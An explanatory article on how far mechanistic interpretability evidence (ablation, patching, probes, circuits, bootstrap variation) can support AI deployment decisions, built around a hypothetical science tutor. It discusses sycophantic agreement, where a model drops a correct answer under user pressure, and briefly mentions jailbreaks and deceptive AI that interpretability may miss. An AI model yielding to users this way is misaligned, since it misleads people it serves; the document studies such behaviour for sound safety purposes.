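# Limits of interpretability evidence for deployment decisions: when a localized mechanism is too unstable to support broad claims

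## What a localized mechanism is and how researchers find one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers read and alter the numbers that pass through a trained language model to find the parts that produce a particular behaviour. Often they find a few attention heads (the components that carry information from one word of the text to another), some neurons, or a single direction in the model's internal space. A small set of parts that researchers credit with a given behaviour is called a localized mechanism. Such a finding appeals to people who must decide whether a model is safe to use, because once the parts are identified, someone can monitor them or switch them off. Its value to them depends on whether it still holds on prompts other than the ones the researchers used.

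One behavior researchers have tried to localize is sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for its source in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice science questions and kept those it answered correctly when asked plainly but wrongly when the user had written something like "I believe the answer is (B)". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a sparse set of attention heads fairly early in the model carried the user's opinion. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on the plain questions.

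Suppose a company wants to offer that model as a science tutor. Its engineers repeat the experiment, switch off the heads, and write in the release file that they have found and disabled the mechanism of sycophantic agreement. Their measurements may be sound, but the claim is broader than the experiment supports, because students also write "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that largely different heads were involved under that kind of pressure. Only 4 of the 10 most influential heads were the same, compared with 8 of 10 when the user still named an answer but worded or placed the opinion differently.

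### The parts of a model

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of such models. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation (researchers use the same word for the output of a single component). The residual stream is the running state at a position, from the first layer to the last. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as an addition, leaving out some rescaling steps:

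h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after that layer's attention step. Attn_ℓ is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads. Each head gathers information from the current and earlier positions, weighting some more than others. The MLP, a block of neurons, processes each position separately. Because every component adds its output to a common total, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and let the rest of the computation continue. Most of the methods below depend on this.

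One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of weights over the numbers in an activation. Projecting an activation onto it gives one number, which researchers hope measures how strongly some concept is present. Adding the direction to the activation may push the model's behaviour towards that concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that finds many directions at once by learning to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Each entry is a sparse autoencoder feature, which researchers usually label by examining the texts that activate it most. The label is a guess, and Barez and colleagues caution that many such features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

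### Four methods, and what each can show

The methods are easiest to follow on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with slots for the names, places and objects. They ran them through GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which was tiny even by 2022 standards. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. They measured success as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Although the model is no longer of much practical interest, *Reading Task Failure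 Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case, partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with.

Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, to see what the model loses. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, so they used the component's average output over sentences of the same template with three unrelated names in the slots. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. A large loss shows that the model relied on the component for those prompts, but the absence of a loss is much weaker evidence that it didn't. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

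Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and a matching sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum sentence with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. This is causal evidence, which is stronger than anything learned from reading activations alone, but it concerns a particular contrast between particular prompts. A model may also compute the same thing along several paths at once, and patching can identify one of them without revealing the others.

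A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, trained to read a property from the model's activations. It can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In a medical study, *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models to predict, before the model began its answer, whether that answer would be a hallucination. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers then tried to reduce hallucination by altering the neurons and directions most closely tied to the signal, in 16 combinations of model and dataset, but gained no reliable control. The signal was not localized either. In BioMistral-7B, 500 random neurons from the best layer gave an AUROC of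 0.807, against 0.808 for the researchers' chosen probe. A team that had published only its selected neurons could have claimed that they were the source of hallucination, and its accuracy figures would not have shown that random neurons did about as well.

The logit lens takes the last step of the model, which converts the final activation into scores for the vocabulary, and applies it early. With the normalization step included, as in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025), the formula is

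logits_ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, LayerNorm is a rescaling, and W_U is the matrix that turns an activation into one score per token. The result is a ranking of the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. The ranking can differ a good deal from one layer to the next, and a word in first place at layer 10 may be gone by the end. The lens also has a bias of its own, towards some vocabulary items and against others, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) traces through nearly the whole depth of the network. Worse for anyone hunting a mechanism, it misses whatever the model has not yet put into the form of an output word. In the sycophancy experiments the lens registered no preference among the answers until after layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Patching found the user's opinion already influencing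 the outcome at about layer 12.

### Circuits and faithfulness

These methods score parts one at a time, or a few together. To say how the parts combine, researchers describe a circuit: a subgraph of the model's components and connections, selected because it reproduces a behaviour when the rest is switched off or replaced. The circuit that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI is still the standard illustration. It consists of 26 attention heads, and its main line runs in three steps:

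1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice and write down where.
2. A second group, the S-inhibition heads (S for the subject of the sentence, here John), passes this on in a form that steers later heads away from "John".
3. The name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Around this line, the team also found supporting heads, eight backup name movers that take over when the regular ones are ablated, and a few heads that make the correct answer less likely. How localized the circuit is depends on what is counted. The paper gives its size as 1.1% of the model, counting every pairing of a head with a token position, but the circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

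Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces on its own. The usual formula compares two prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one that differs just enough to call for another answer. In the version given by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, it is

faithfulness = [M_circuit(clean) − M_circuit(corrupted)] / [M_model(clean) − M_model(corrupted)]

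where M is a score such as the logit difference. To obtain M_circuit, the experimenter freezes every connection outside the circuit at the value it has on the corrupted prompt, and lets only the circuit respond to the input. On the corrupted prompt, therefore, the circuit and the full model score the same.

The clean prompt is the one about John and Mary. The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave a drink to" in its second half, so the correct answer becomes "John". In this example with invented numbers, the full model's logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a change of 5. The circuit alone scores 2 and −2, a change of 4, so its faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

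The ideal value is 1, and higher values are not better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sentence is reworded in a way that confuses the full model, whose score now moves only from −1 to 1, while the circuit's moves from −1 to 2. The ratio is 3/2, and the circuit describes the model less accurately because it outperforms it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a real case when they ran the 2022 circuit on sentences with two extra mentions of Mary. The full model's average logit difference was 1.227 and the circuit's was 3.174, so their simpler measure, the ratio of the two scores, was 2.586. When the full model barely responds to the change of prompt, the denominator in the ratio of changes is close to zero, and that ratio can take almost any value, including a negative one.

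The IOI circuit did well on the task it was found on. Its logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance. The same paper gives two reasons not to treat this figure as 87% of an explanation. First, a reduced circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer, was about as faithful as the full one, so two different circuits can pass the same test. Second, the researchers tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were picked at random, but when a search procedure looked for sets that would make them differ, the gap rose as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. All of these scores are also averages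 over the prompts that the researchers happened to write, which is a serious limitation because Wu and colleagues found that different templates of the same task, IOI included, activated different circuits.

### What a deployment decision specifies

The evidence is meant to support a deployment decision, which allows, restricts or refuses a specified use of a specified model version. The question "Is this model safe?" is too vague to answer with a circuit or any other evidence. A usable statement of the decision specifies the model version, the users, the inputs they will send, the tools the model can operate, the safeguards around it, and the harm the decision-maker fears. The table lists these details for the imaginary science tutor, alongside the conditions under which Chen and colleagues obtained their result.

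| | The science tutor (imaginary) | The experiments of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several heads switched off | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other models, with and without ablation |
| Users | Pupils aged 14 to 18 | None; the researchers constructed the prompts |
| Inputs | Long conversations, mixed subjects, half-formed questions | Science and trivia questions, with one wrong opinion or one expression of doubt |
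| Tools | Web search | None |
| Safeguards | A teacher reviews a sample of conversations | None |
| Harm feared | A pupil leaves with a false belief that the model could have corrected | A switch from a right answer to a wrong one |

A change in any row makes a new decision, and the old evidence may no longer apply. This includes the model version, the row people are most tempted to treat as a formality. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, models of about the same size, the opinion signal was spread over a broader set of heads than in Llama, so a company that switched from Llama to either model could not reuse the short list of heads. The IOI work found a similar difference within a single model family. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, again found a small number of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but unlike the name movers in GPT-2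 small, not all of them attended to the two names.

How much a gap in the other rows matters depends on the harm it could cause. If the tutor only sets practice questions and an answer key corrects its mistakes afterwards, a pupil who talks it out of a right answer loses a few minutes. The same model, with the same heads switched off, might also tell a clinic's patients whether two medicines are safe together, and abandoning a right answer there could harm someone. Patients could naturally ask "Are you sure?", and most of the switched-off heads are not the ones that respond to that question.

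## Stating what the mechanism is supposed to show

The tutoring company claimed more in its release file than its engineers had measured. A decision to release the tutor based on such a measurement depends on several claims, each broader than the last and each requiring additional evidence.

| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These heads mattered on these prompts | An ablation or patching experiment, with other heads for comparison |
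| These heads perform the task of passing on the user's opinion | Tests of what their output contains and what it does in other prompts, with controls for everything else the intervention moves |
| The model gives in to users this way | Evidence that the heads work together as described, that no other route produces the behaviour, and that both points survive rewording |
| The model is safe as a tutor for pupils aged 14 to 18 | Evidence about other inputs, other harms and the safeguards, much of it from outside interpretability |

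In published work, the choice of verb often makes a claim stronger than the evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses requests, the researcher can report that effect for the tested conditions. The result does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal).

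In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the same team found that 53.5% used wording that could suggest more than the method had established. The share averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. A language model made the initial classifications under human oversight, and the total depends on how one reads stock phrases such as "the circuit", which may mean the only circuit or just the one the researchers found. If such phrases count as harmless, the overall share falls to 47%. The study examined only wording, so it doesn't show that the findings were wrong, but someone who has only a release file has little else to judge the claims by.

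### What a head contributes

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examines the step from "this head mattered" to "this head performs the task". The paper separates four tests that researchers often run together:

1. Necessity: does switching the head off damage the behaviour?
2. Decodability: can a probe read the relevant information from the head's output?
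3. Same-prompt repair: after an ablation, does putting the head's original output back into the same prompt undo the damage?
4. Cross-prompt transfer: if the researcher moves the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation, does the model carry out the computation from the first prompt?

Quirke used three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts came from five families of one-step tasks: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Pairing each model with each task family gives 15 cells, and the full transfer test with its controls covered roughly 8 of them. Quirke selected heads whose removal hurt one family more than any other, taking the top five in each cell.

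Quirke's most detailed case is clock times in Qwen, where each prompt asks for the time some hours before or after a given time. Switching off the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest loss in any other task family was 0.486 nats, a factor of 1.6. The heads were therefore necessary, and fairly specific to this family. They also passed the decodability test, since across Qwen's task families a simple classifier reading the selected heads identified a prompt's family with an accuracy between 0.77 and 0.91.

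For the repair test, Quirke restored the original output of L0H0 (head 0 in layer 0), the leading head of the five. Restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 0.06, so the head makes its contribution while the model processes the question. For all five heads together, the difference was smaller, with 0.72 repaired at the prompt positions and 0.48 at the answer positions.

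Quirke's experiments do not establish that L0H0 signals whether to add or subtract, because a similar effect appeared when the operation did not change. Moving L0H0's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, making it more than three times as likely. An operation signal would be expected to have this effect. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation and differed only in surface form, the log-probability of the answer to the prompt that supplied the activation rose by 1.338 nats.

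The role claim fails because the patch moved the score slightly more in the control, where there was no change of operation to transfer. The 1.209 nats are therefore not evidence that L0H0 carries an instruction to add. Other candidate answers also rose, including some in the wrong format, which suggests that the patch transferred much of the first prompt's general context. The narrower finding still holds, since Qwen does depend on L0H0 while processing these questions. But the experiment found no evidence that an engineer could switch the model from subtraction to addition by editing this head.

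The failure extended beyond clock times. Quirke's table of representative results includes eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, with the repair coming at the prompt positions, but none of them transferred a computation cleanly. One head that Llama needed for questions about digits repaired all of its damage, but moving it to another prompt changed the score by 0.001.

Failing the transfer test does not prove that a model has no portable instruction to add. Quirke tested whether the method could detect such an instruction, with mixed results. Adding a known task direction to an incomplete Qwen prompt raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same direction never overrode a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, the method found a state that could override the prompt in one of three training runs, and the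 other two were inconclusive. The study was also small, with 25 items per family in a fixed template, so nobody knows whether even the positive results would survive a rewording. The main transfer tests covered attention heads but not MLPs. Finally, a head might take part in addition without storing anything that works elsewhere, so a failed transfer is evidence against the claim that the head carries the instruction to add, but not against the claim that it contributes to addition.

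### How the parts fit together

To say that the model does a task in a certain way, a researcher also has to know how the heads combine. Circuit descriptions usually rest on patching one component at a time, and Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show what this can miss. Let head A feed head B, and summarize their outputs as single numbers, a and b. In the simplest case B responds to A along a straight line, b = ma + c. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes, and the result stays on that line. When the experimenter patches B, A keeps its usual value, a₀. Now consider the expression

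(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The second bracket is zero whenever only A is patched, and the first is zero whenever only B is patched. Two accounts of the model that differ by this expression therefore predict the same result for every single-head measurement but different results when both heads change. Real models are not exactly linear. In 185 runs on three of them, single-head patching always detected some of the interaction, but in 171 of those runs patching both heads at once made it more than ten times as visible.

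The remedy is to run the missing combinations by changing A and measuring twice, once with B's output replaced and once with B held at its usual output. Kadu and colleagues did this on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, in which the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. The team then preregistered its size criteria and repeated the test on 24 new prompts, and the results met the criteria in all 8 templates. They still describe the result as exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads remained unresolved.

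### Triangulation

An account of how the heads combine may still hold for only one wording of the prompt. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a rule for accepting or rejecting a candidate circuit, whatever method produced it. The rule requires necessity, sufficiency and invariance. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Invariance means that both effects keep their direction and stay large enough across a reference family, which is Long's term for a set of prompts that differ in form but share the relevant meaning.

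Long's worked example is translation into French, where the model may have to choose a masculine, feminine or gender-inclusive form. English, German and Spanish sentences with the same content and the same information about gender belong to one reference family. Changing "he" to "she" alters the meaning that matters, so the new sentence falls outside it. The researcher fixes the pass marks in advance and then checks four predictions:

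- Ablating the circuit weakens the behaviour by at least the set amount.
- Patching the circuit with activations from a sentence that requires a different gender moves the output in the predicted direction, again by at least a set amount.
- Patching it with activations from a sentence of the same meaning in another language changes almost nothing.
- Patching parts that only register which language the text is in also changes almost nothing.

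The triangulation score is the share of interventions that turn out as predicted, and it must reach a threshold in every language separately, because an average could hide a failure. If four versions of a prompt scored 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.55 (invented numbers) and the threshold were 0.8, the mean of 0.85 would pass, but the claim would fail because of the last version. To set the threshold, Long suggests running the same procedure on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and choosing a value that few of them reach.

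The prediction about sentences with the same meaning serves much the same purpose as Quirke's same-computation control. It catches interventions that shift the output for reasons unrelated to the proposed role. Long also allows the circuit to use different parts in different languages, as long as each version behaves as predicted. This is realistic, given that Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different templates of one task. But a claim can then pass without yielding the single short list of heads to switch off that the tutoring company wanted.

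Long proposes triangulation and describes experiments on several small multilingual models but gives no results, so it isn't clear how many published circuits would pass. The outcome also depends heavily on the reference family. If one version subtly changes the meaning, the rule may reject a sound circuit or accept a spurious one. If a model has redundant circuits, more than one may pass, so passing does not show that a circuit is the only one that produces the behavior.

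Features found with one form of a task may not appear when the form varies. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searches for translation features in two Gemma models, using four settings with different combinations of source, target and prompt language. In Gemma 3, 206 sparse autoencoder features recurred consistently for translation from Chinese to Japanese when the prompt was in Chinese, and 65 when it was in English. Only 22 recurred in all four settings, and a separate causal test is needed to show whether those features still affect the translation when the languages change.

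### Carrying a claim over to another model

Reference families vary the prompt and keep the model fixed, but developers also replace their models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. Their components could correspond in five respects: what they do, where in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Trott treats the first, function, as the minimum. Researchers can use the other four to predict more about a model nobody has examined yet.

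Trott's case study examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four small Pythia models, each trained nine times with only the random seed changed. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their location varied between runs. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A list of head numbers from one run can therefore point to the wrong parts of a model with the same design and training data. Trott measured where the heads attend, not how they affect the output, so the study leaves open whether they do the same job in every run.

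A deployment decision concerns one model version, so the tutoring company doesn't need a theory that covers all models until it installs an update. It could then use automated tools to search for the heads again. Trott considers the objection that such tools make a theory of generalization unnecessary, and replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble each other. Repeating the search is still the safer course for the company.

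### Existence claims and universal claims

A single template can show that a harmful mechanism exists. If a model abandons a right answer after a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and patching traces the switch to certain heads, then the model contains a mechanism for giving in to users. Further templates may show how widely the mechanism operates, but they cannot show that it is absent. A single template cannot show that a model has no such mechanism, because that claim covers every prompt and every part of the network. The mechanism may respond only to wording that the researchers did not try, such as "Are you sure?"

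Existence claims can also be wrong. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the assumptions behind activation patching, including that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. They cite an experiment in which patching the direction for a known feature changed the behaviour as expected, but so did patching a direction at right angles to it. If a patch activates a dormant pathway, the experiment shows that the edited model can misbehave, but not that the unedited model does. An existence claim is therefore safest when the harmful behaviour already occurs in the unedited model.

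Universal claims are easy to miss because they often look like plain descriptions. "The model does the task this way" implies that it does not also do it another way, which is why the backup name movers in the IOI circuit matter. "The model is safe for this use" implies that nothing in the network will cause the feared harm in that use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one proposed way to reach such a conclusion, called enumerative safety. If researchers could identify all of a network's components and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably cannot explain how to make such weapons. Whether this can work beyond toy models is an open question. The argument also fails if the tools are too coarse to pick out the dangerous reasoning, as *Safety Cases* (2024) points out. The essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive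 AI* raises the same difficulty about deception, since a researcher who finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one.

A universal claim can be tested if it specifies which inputs it covers and what failure rate it allows, although supporting it may take many cases. Quirke added a direction to Qwen's activations to try to make it add instead of subtract, or subtract instead of add, within a two-step calculation. This failed in all 32 trials of each kind, but with so few trials the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%.

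### A claim that could fail

The claim "We found and disabled the mechanism of sycophantic agreement" is hard to test because the engineers never specified what result would count against it. This problem is also common in research. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none included a test that could have falsified its causal claim, though three included a partial check. The count is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because they chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether a claim is causal and what it assumes, stress-test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

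Other researchers have arrived at similar lists. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a model of the fruit fly's visual system, recommends specifying the model family, intervention, circuit representation, and particular trained network for each claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist and a tool that uses a language model to search a written explanation for evidence on each point. Such a tool can find a missing control, but a person still has to judge whether the controls are adequate.

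A deployment decision also requires the tested population: the prompts, templates, layers and model version from which the researchers drew their cases. With invented heads and thresholds, the engineers could have written:

> In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the outputs of four named heads in layers 9 to 13 with their average values prevents at least half of the switches from a right answer to a wrong one when a single user message names a wrong option. It lowers accuracy on plainly worded questions by no more than 2 percentage points. We tested only this model version, with ablation only at those layers, on English multiple-choice science questions from one named collection, using 12 listed templates that we had not used to find the heads. The claim fails if any template misses either figure, or if ablating four random heads from the same layers works as well. It does not cover users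 who express doubt without naming an answer, longer conversations, other subjects or later versions of the model.

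## Repeating the analysis to measure its own variation

Before the tutoring company runs its experiment on the 12 templates it listed, it needs to measure how much the search results vary when the template stays the same and only the science questions change. Only 4 of the 10 most influential heads for sycophancy stayed the same when the user expressed doubt instead of naming an answer, which may be evidence of a second mechanism. But if only 5 of 10 heads matched when the researchers kept the template and drew new questions, the search would be so erratic that 4 of 10 would be very weak evidence of one. If 9 of 10 matched, the change in the user's message would be the likely reason for the drop to 4.

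Repeat variation is how much a result changes when someone repeats the analysis on fresh data of the same kind or with equally defensible settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is an estimate from a sample, like a poll result, and that researchers should publish its variation along with it.

### The procedure

1. Take the prompts used to find the circuit and draw a new set of the same size from them at random, with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice and others not at all. Statisticians call this bootstrap resampling. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 such sets.
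2. Run the whole discovery again on each set, from scoring the connections (or edges) to selecting the circuit. Retesting the old circuit on new prompts would not reveal whether the search would have found it again.
3. Compute the overlap of every pair of circuits. A hundred circuits give 4,950 pairs.
4. Compute each circuit's error, which is the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's.
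5. Return to the original prompts and change the settings: the method of scoring edges, the way of combining scores across prompts (a sum or a median, for instance), and the corrupted prompt or other source of replacement values.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. One of the lowest values in the study comes from the greater-than task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" and should favour a later year. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one group of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges. Another, which combined scores by their median and took its replacement values from the corrupted prompt instead of an average, gave 10. The two circuits shared 3 edges, so

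J = 3 / (28 + 10 − 3) = 3/35 ≈ 0.086

This score is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. Yet the circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20. A team that had run only one of these analyses would have had no reason to suspect the other result.

### How far circuits move on resampled data

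The variation begins with the scores of single edges. Méloux and colleagues used patching to measure the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small for each prompt in the IOI task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Exact patching is too slow for most purposes, so researchers usually estimate the effect with edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in the activation. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

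These figures describe differences between single prompts, and averaging over many prompts reduces them. But the search then applies a cutoff, so an edge that scores just above it in one sample and just below it in the next will appear in only one of the two circuits, even though its estimated effect has hardly changed.

The bootstrap test used EAP-IG, a refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. It covered IOI, greater-than, and subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Each cell gives the mean overlap, then the mean circuit error.

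| Model | Greater-than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67; 0.11 | 1.00; 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42; 0.21 | 0.39; 0.66 | 0.66; 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33; 0.21 | 0.34; 0.69 | 0.69; 0.75 |

The average overlap is 0.561, but this includes one perfect score from a case where the default settings returned a circuit of one edge. Without that case, the average falls to 0.50. In the two Llama models, the agreement circuits overlapped by about two thirds but gave a different answer from the full model on at least three quarters of the prompts. A search can return nearly the same bad circuit every time, so overlap means little unless the error is reported with it. Some of the GPT-2 small results also fell into separate clusters, as if the search were switching between a few distinct circuits, which an average over all pairs doesn't show.

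Drawing new datasets from the task's generator, instead of resampling one dataset, gave a higher average overlap of 0.790. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more stable than its individual edges. However, the error for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI also fell, from 0.66 to 0.15, so the two tests probably differed in more than how the prompts were drawn. A release file should therefore state which kind of repetition produced its figure.

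The study has other limits. Its largest model has about a billion parameters, its tasks have short, rule-governed answers, and all its circuits come from EAP and its variants. The exact measurements cover only one model and one task. The Jaccard index also gives every edge equal weight, regardless of importance, so circuits with low scores could still share a stable core.

### A steadier way of scoring edges

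Some of the variation comes from the scoring method, and better methods can reduce it. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which corrects a weakness in EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. Let a_k be an activation at step k and g_k the gradient there. The scores are

EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_(K−1)) / K

CEAP: g_0(a_1 − a_0) + … + g_(K−1)(a_K − a_(K−1))

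EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total movement by the average gradient, which gives every step equal weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. The difference matters when an activation does most of its moving while the output is insensitive to it, as A does in this example, adapted from the paper's proof:

| Step | Movement of A | Gradient for A | Movement of B | Gradient for B |
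|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

A changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and B changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG gives A a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11, and B a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it ranks the less important activation first. The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, but this does not affect their order. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real networks mix their branches in more complicated ways, so the proof gives reason to expect better rankings but does not guarantee them.

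To test CEAP, the team drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task, ran the search on each sample, and compared the six pairs of circuits. They tested two GPT-2 and two Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and mostly kept templates separate because circuits differ between templates. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The results appear only as curves, with no summary number, so it is hard to say how much variation CEAP removes in general. Its circuits were also not consistently more faithful. A company has good reason to prefer CEAP, but it would still have to measure the remaining variation.

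### Changing the settings

A better scoring method cannot help if two competent analysts make different choices elsewhere in the analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) preregistered a grid of analysis choices, all taken from published implementations, and applied it to GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The grid varied seven choices, including the scoring method, the ablation, the corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric and the sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

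A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator, specifying which layers contributed most and how large the circuit was. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers.

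Requiring every analyst to use the same prompt sample lowered the disagreement rate only to 73.1%, while requiring the same evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4%. A team that only resampled its prompts would have missed most of the variation. But the exact percentages depend on the grid, and more than half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four metrics. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

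In the tests by Méloux and colleagues, changing the settings on IOI lowered the overlap between circuits to 0.071. The two circuits had 6 and 9 edges and shared only one. This is weaker evidence of rival explanations than the greater-than result, because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of the prompts. The team also varied the corruption by adding random noise to the model's input. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2, so researchers should also vary the strength of the corruption and report it.

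### What counts as a high overlap

An overlap of 0.14 sounds poor, yet it can be far above chance. If two circuits of k edges are picked at random from a model with E edges, they share k²/E edges on average, and their overlap is roughly

k / (2E − k)

Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so the overlap expected by chance between circuits of 200 edges is about 0.003. The mean overlap in the grid was 0.14, about 45 times higher. But overlap above chance is easy to get in so large a graph, so it is weak evidence that analysts would name the same mechanism.

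The random circuits must also match the discovered ones in size. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, statements based on random circuits disagreed less often (67.7%) than those based on discovered ones (73.2%). This happened because random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touched every component of the model, so they all produced the same statement. But among circuits of equal size, statements based on random circuits disagreed more often (42.3%) than those based on discovered ones (27.5%).

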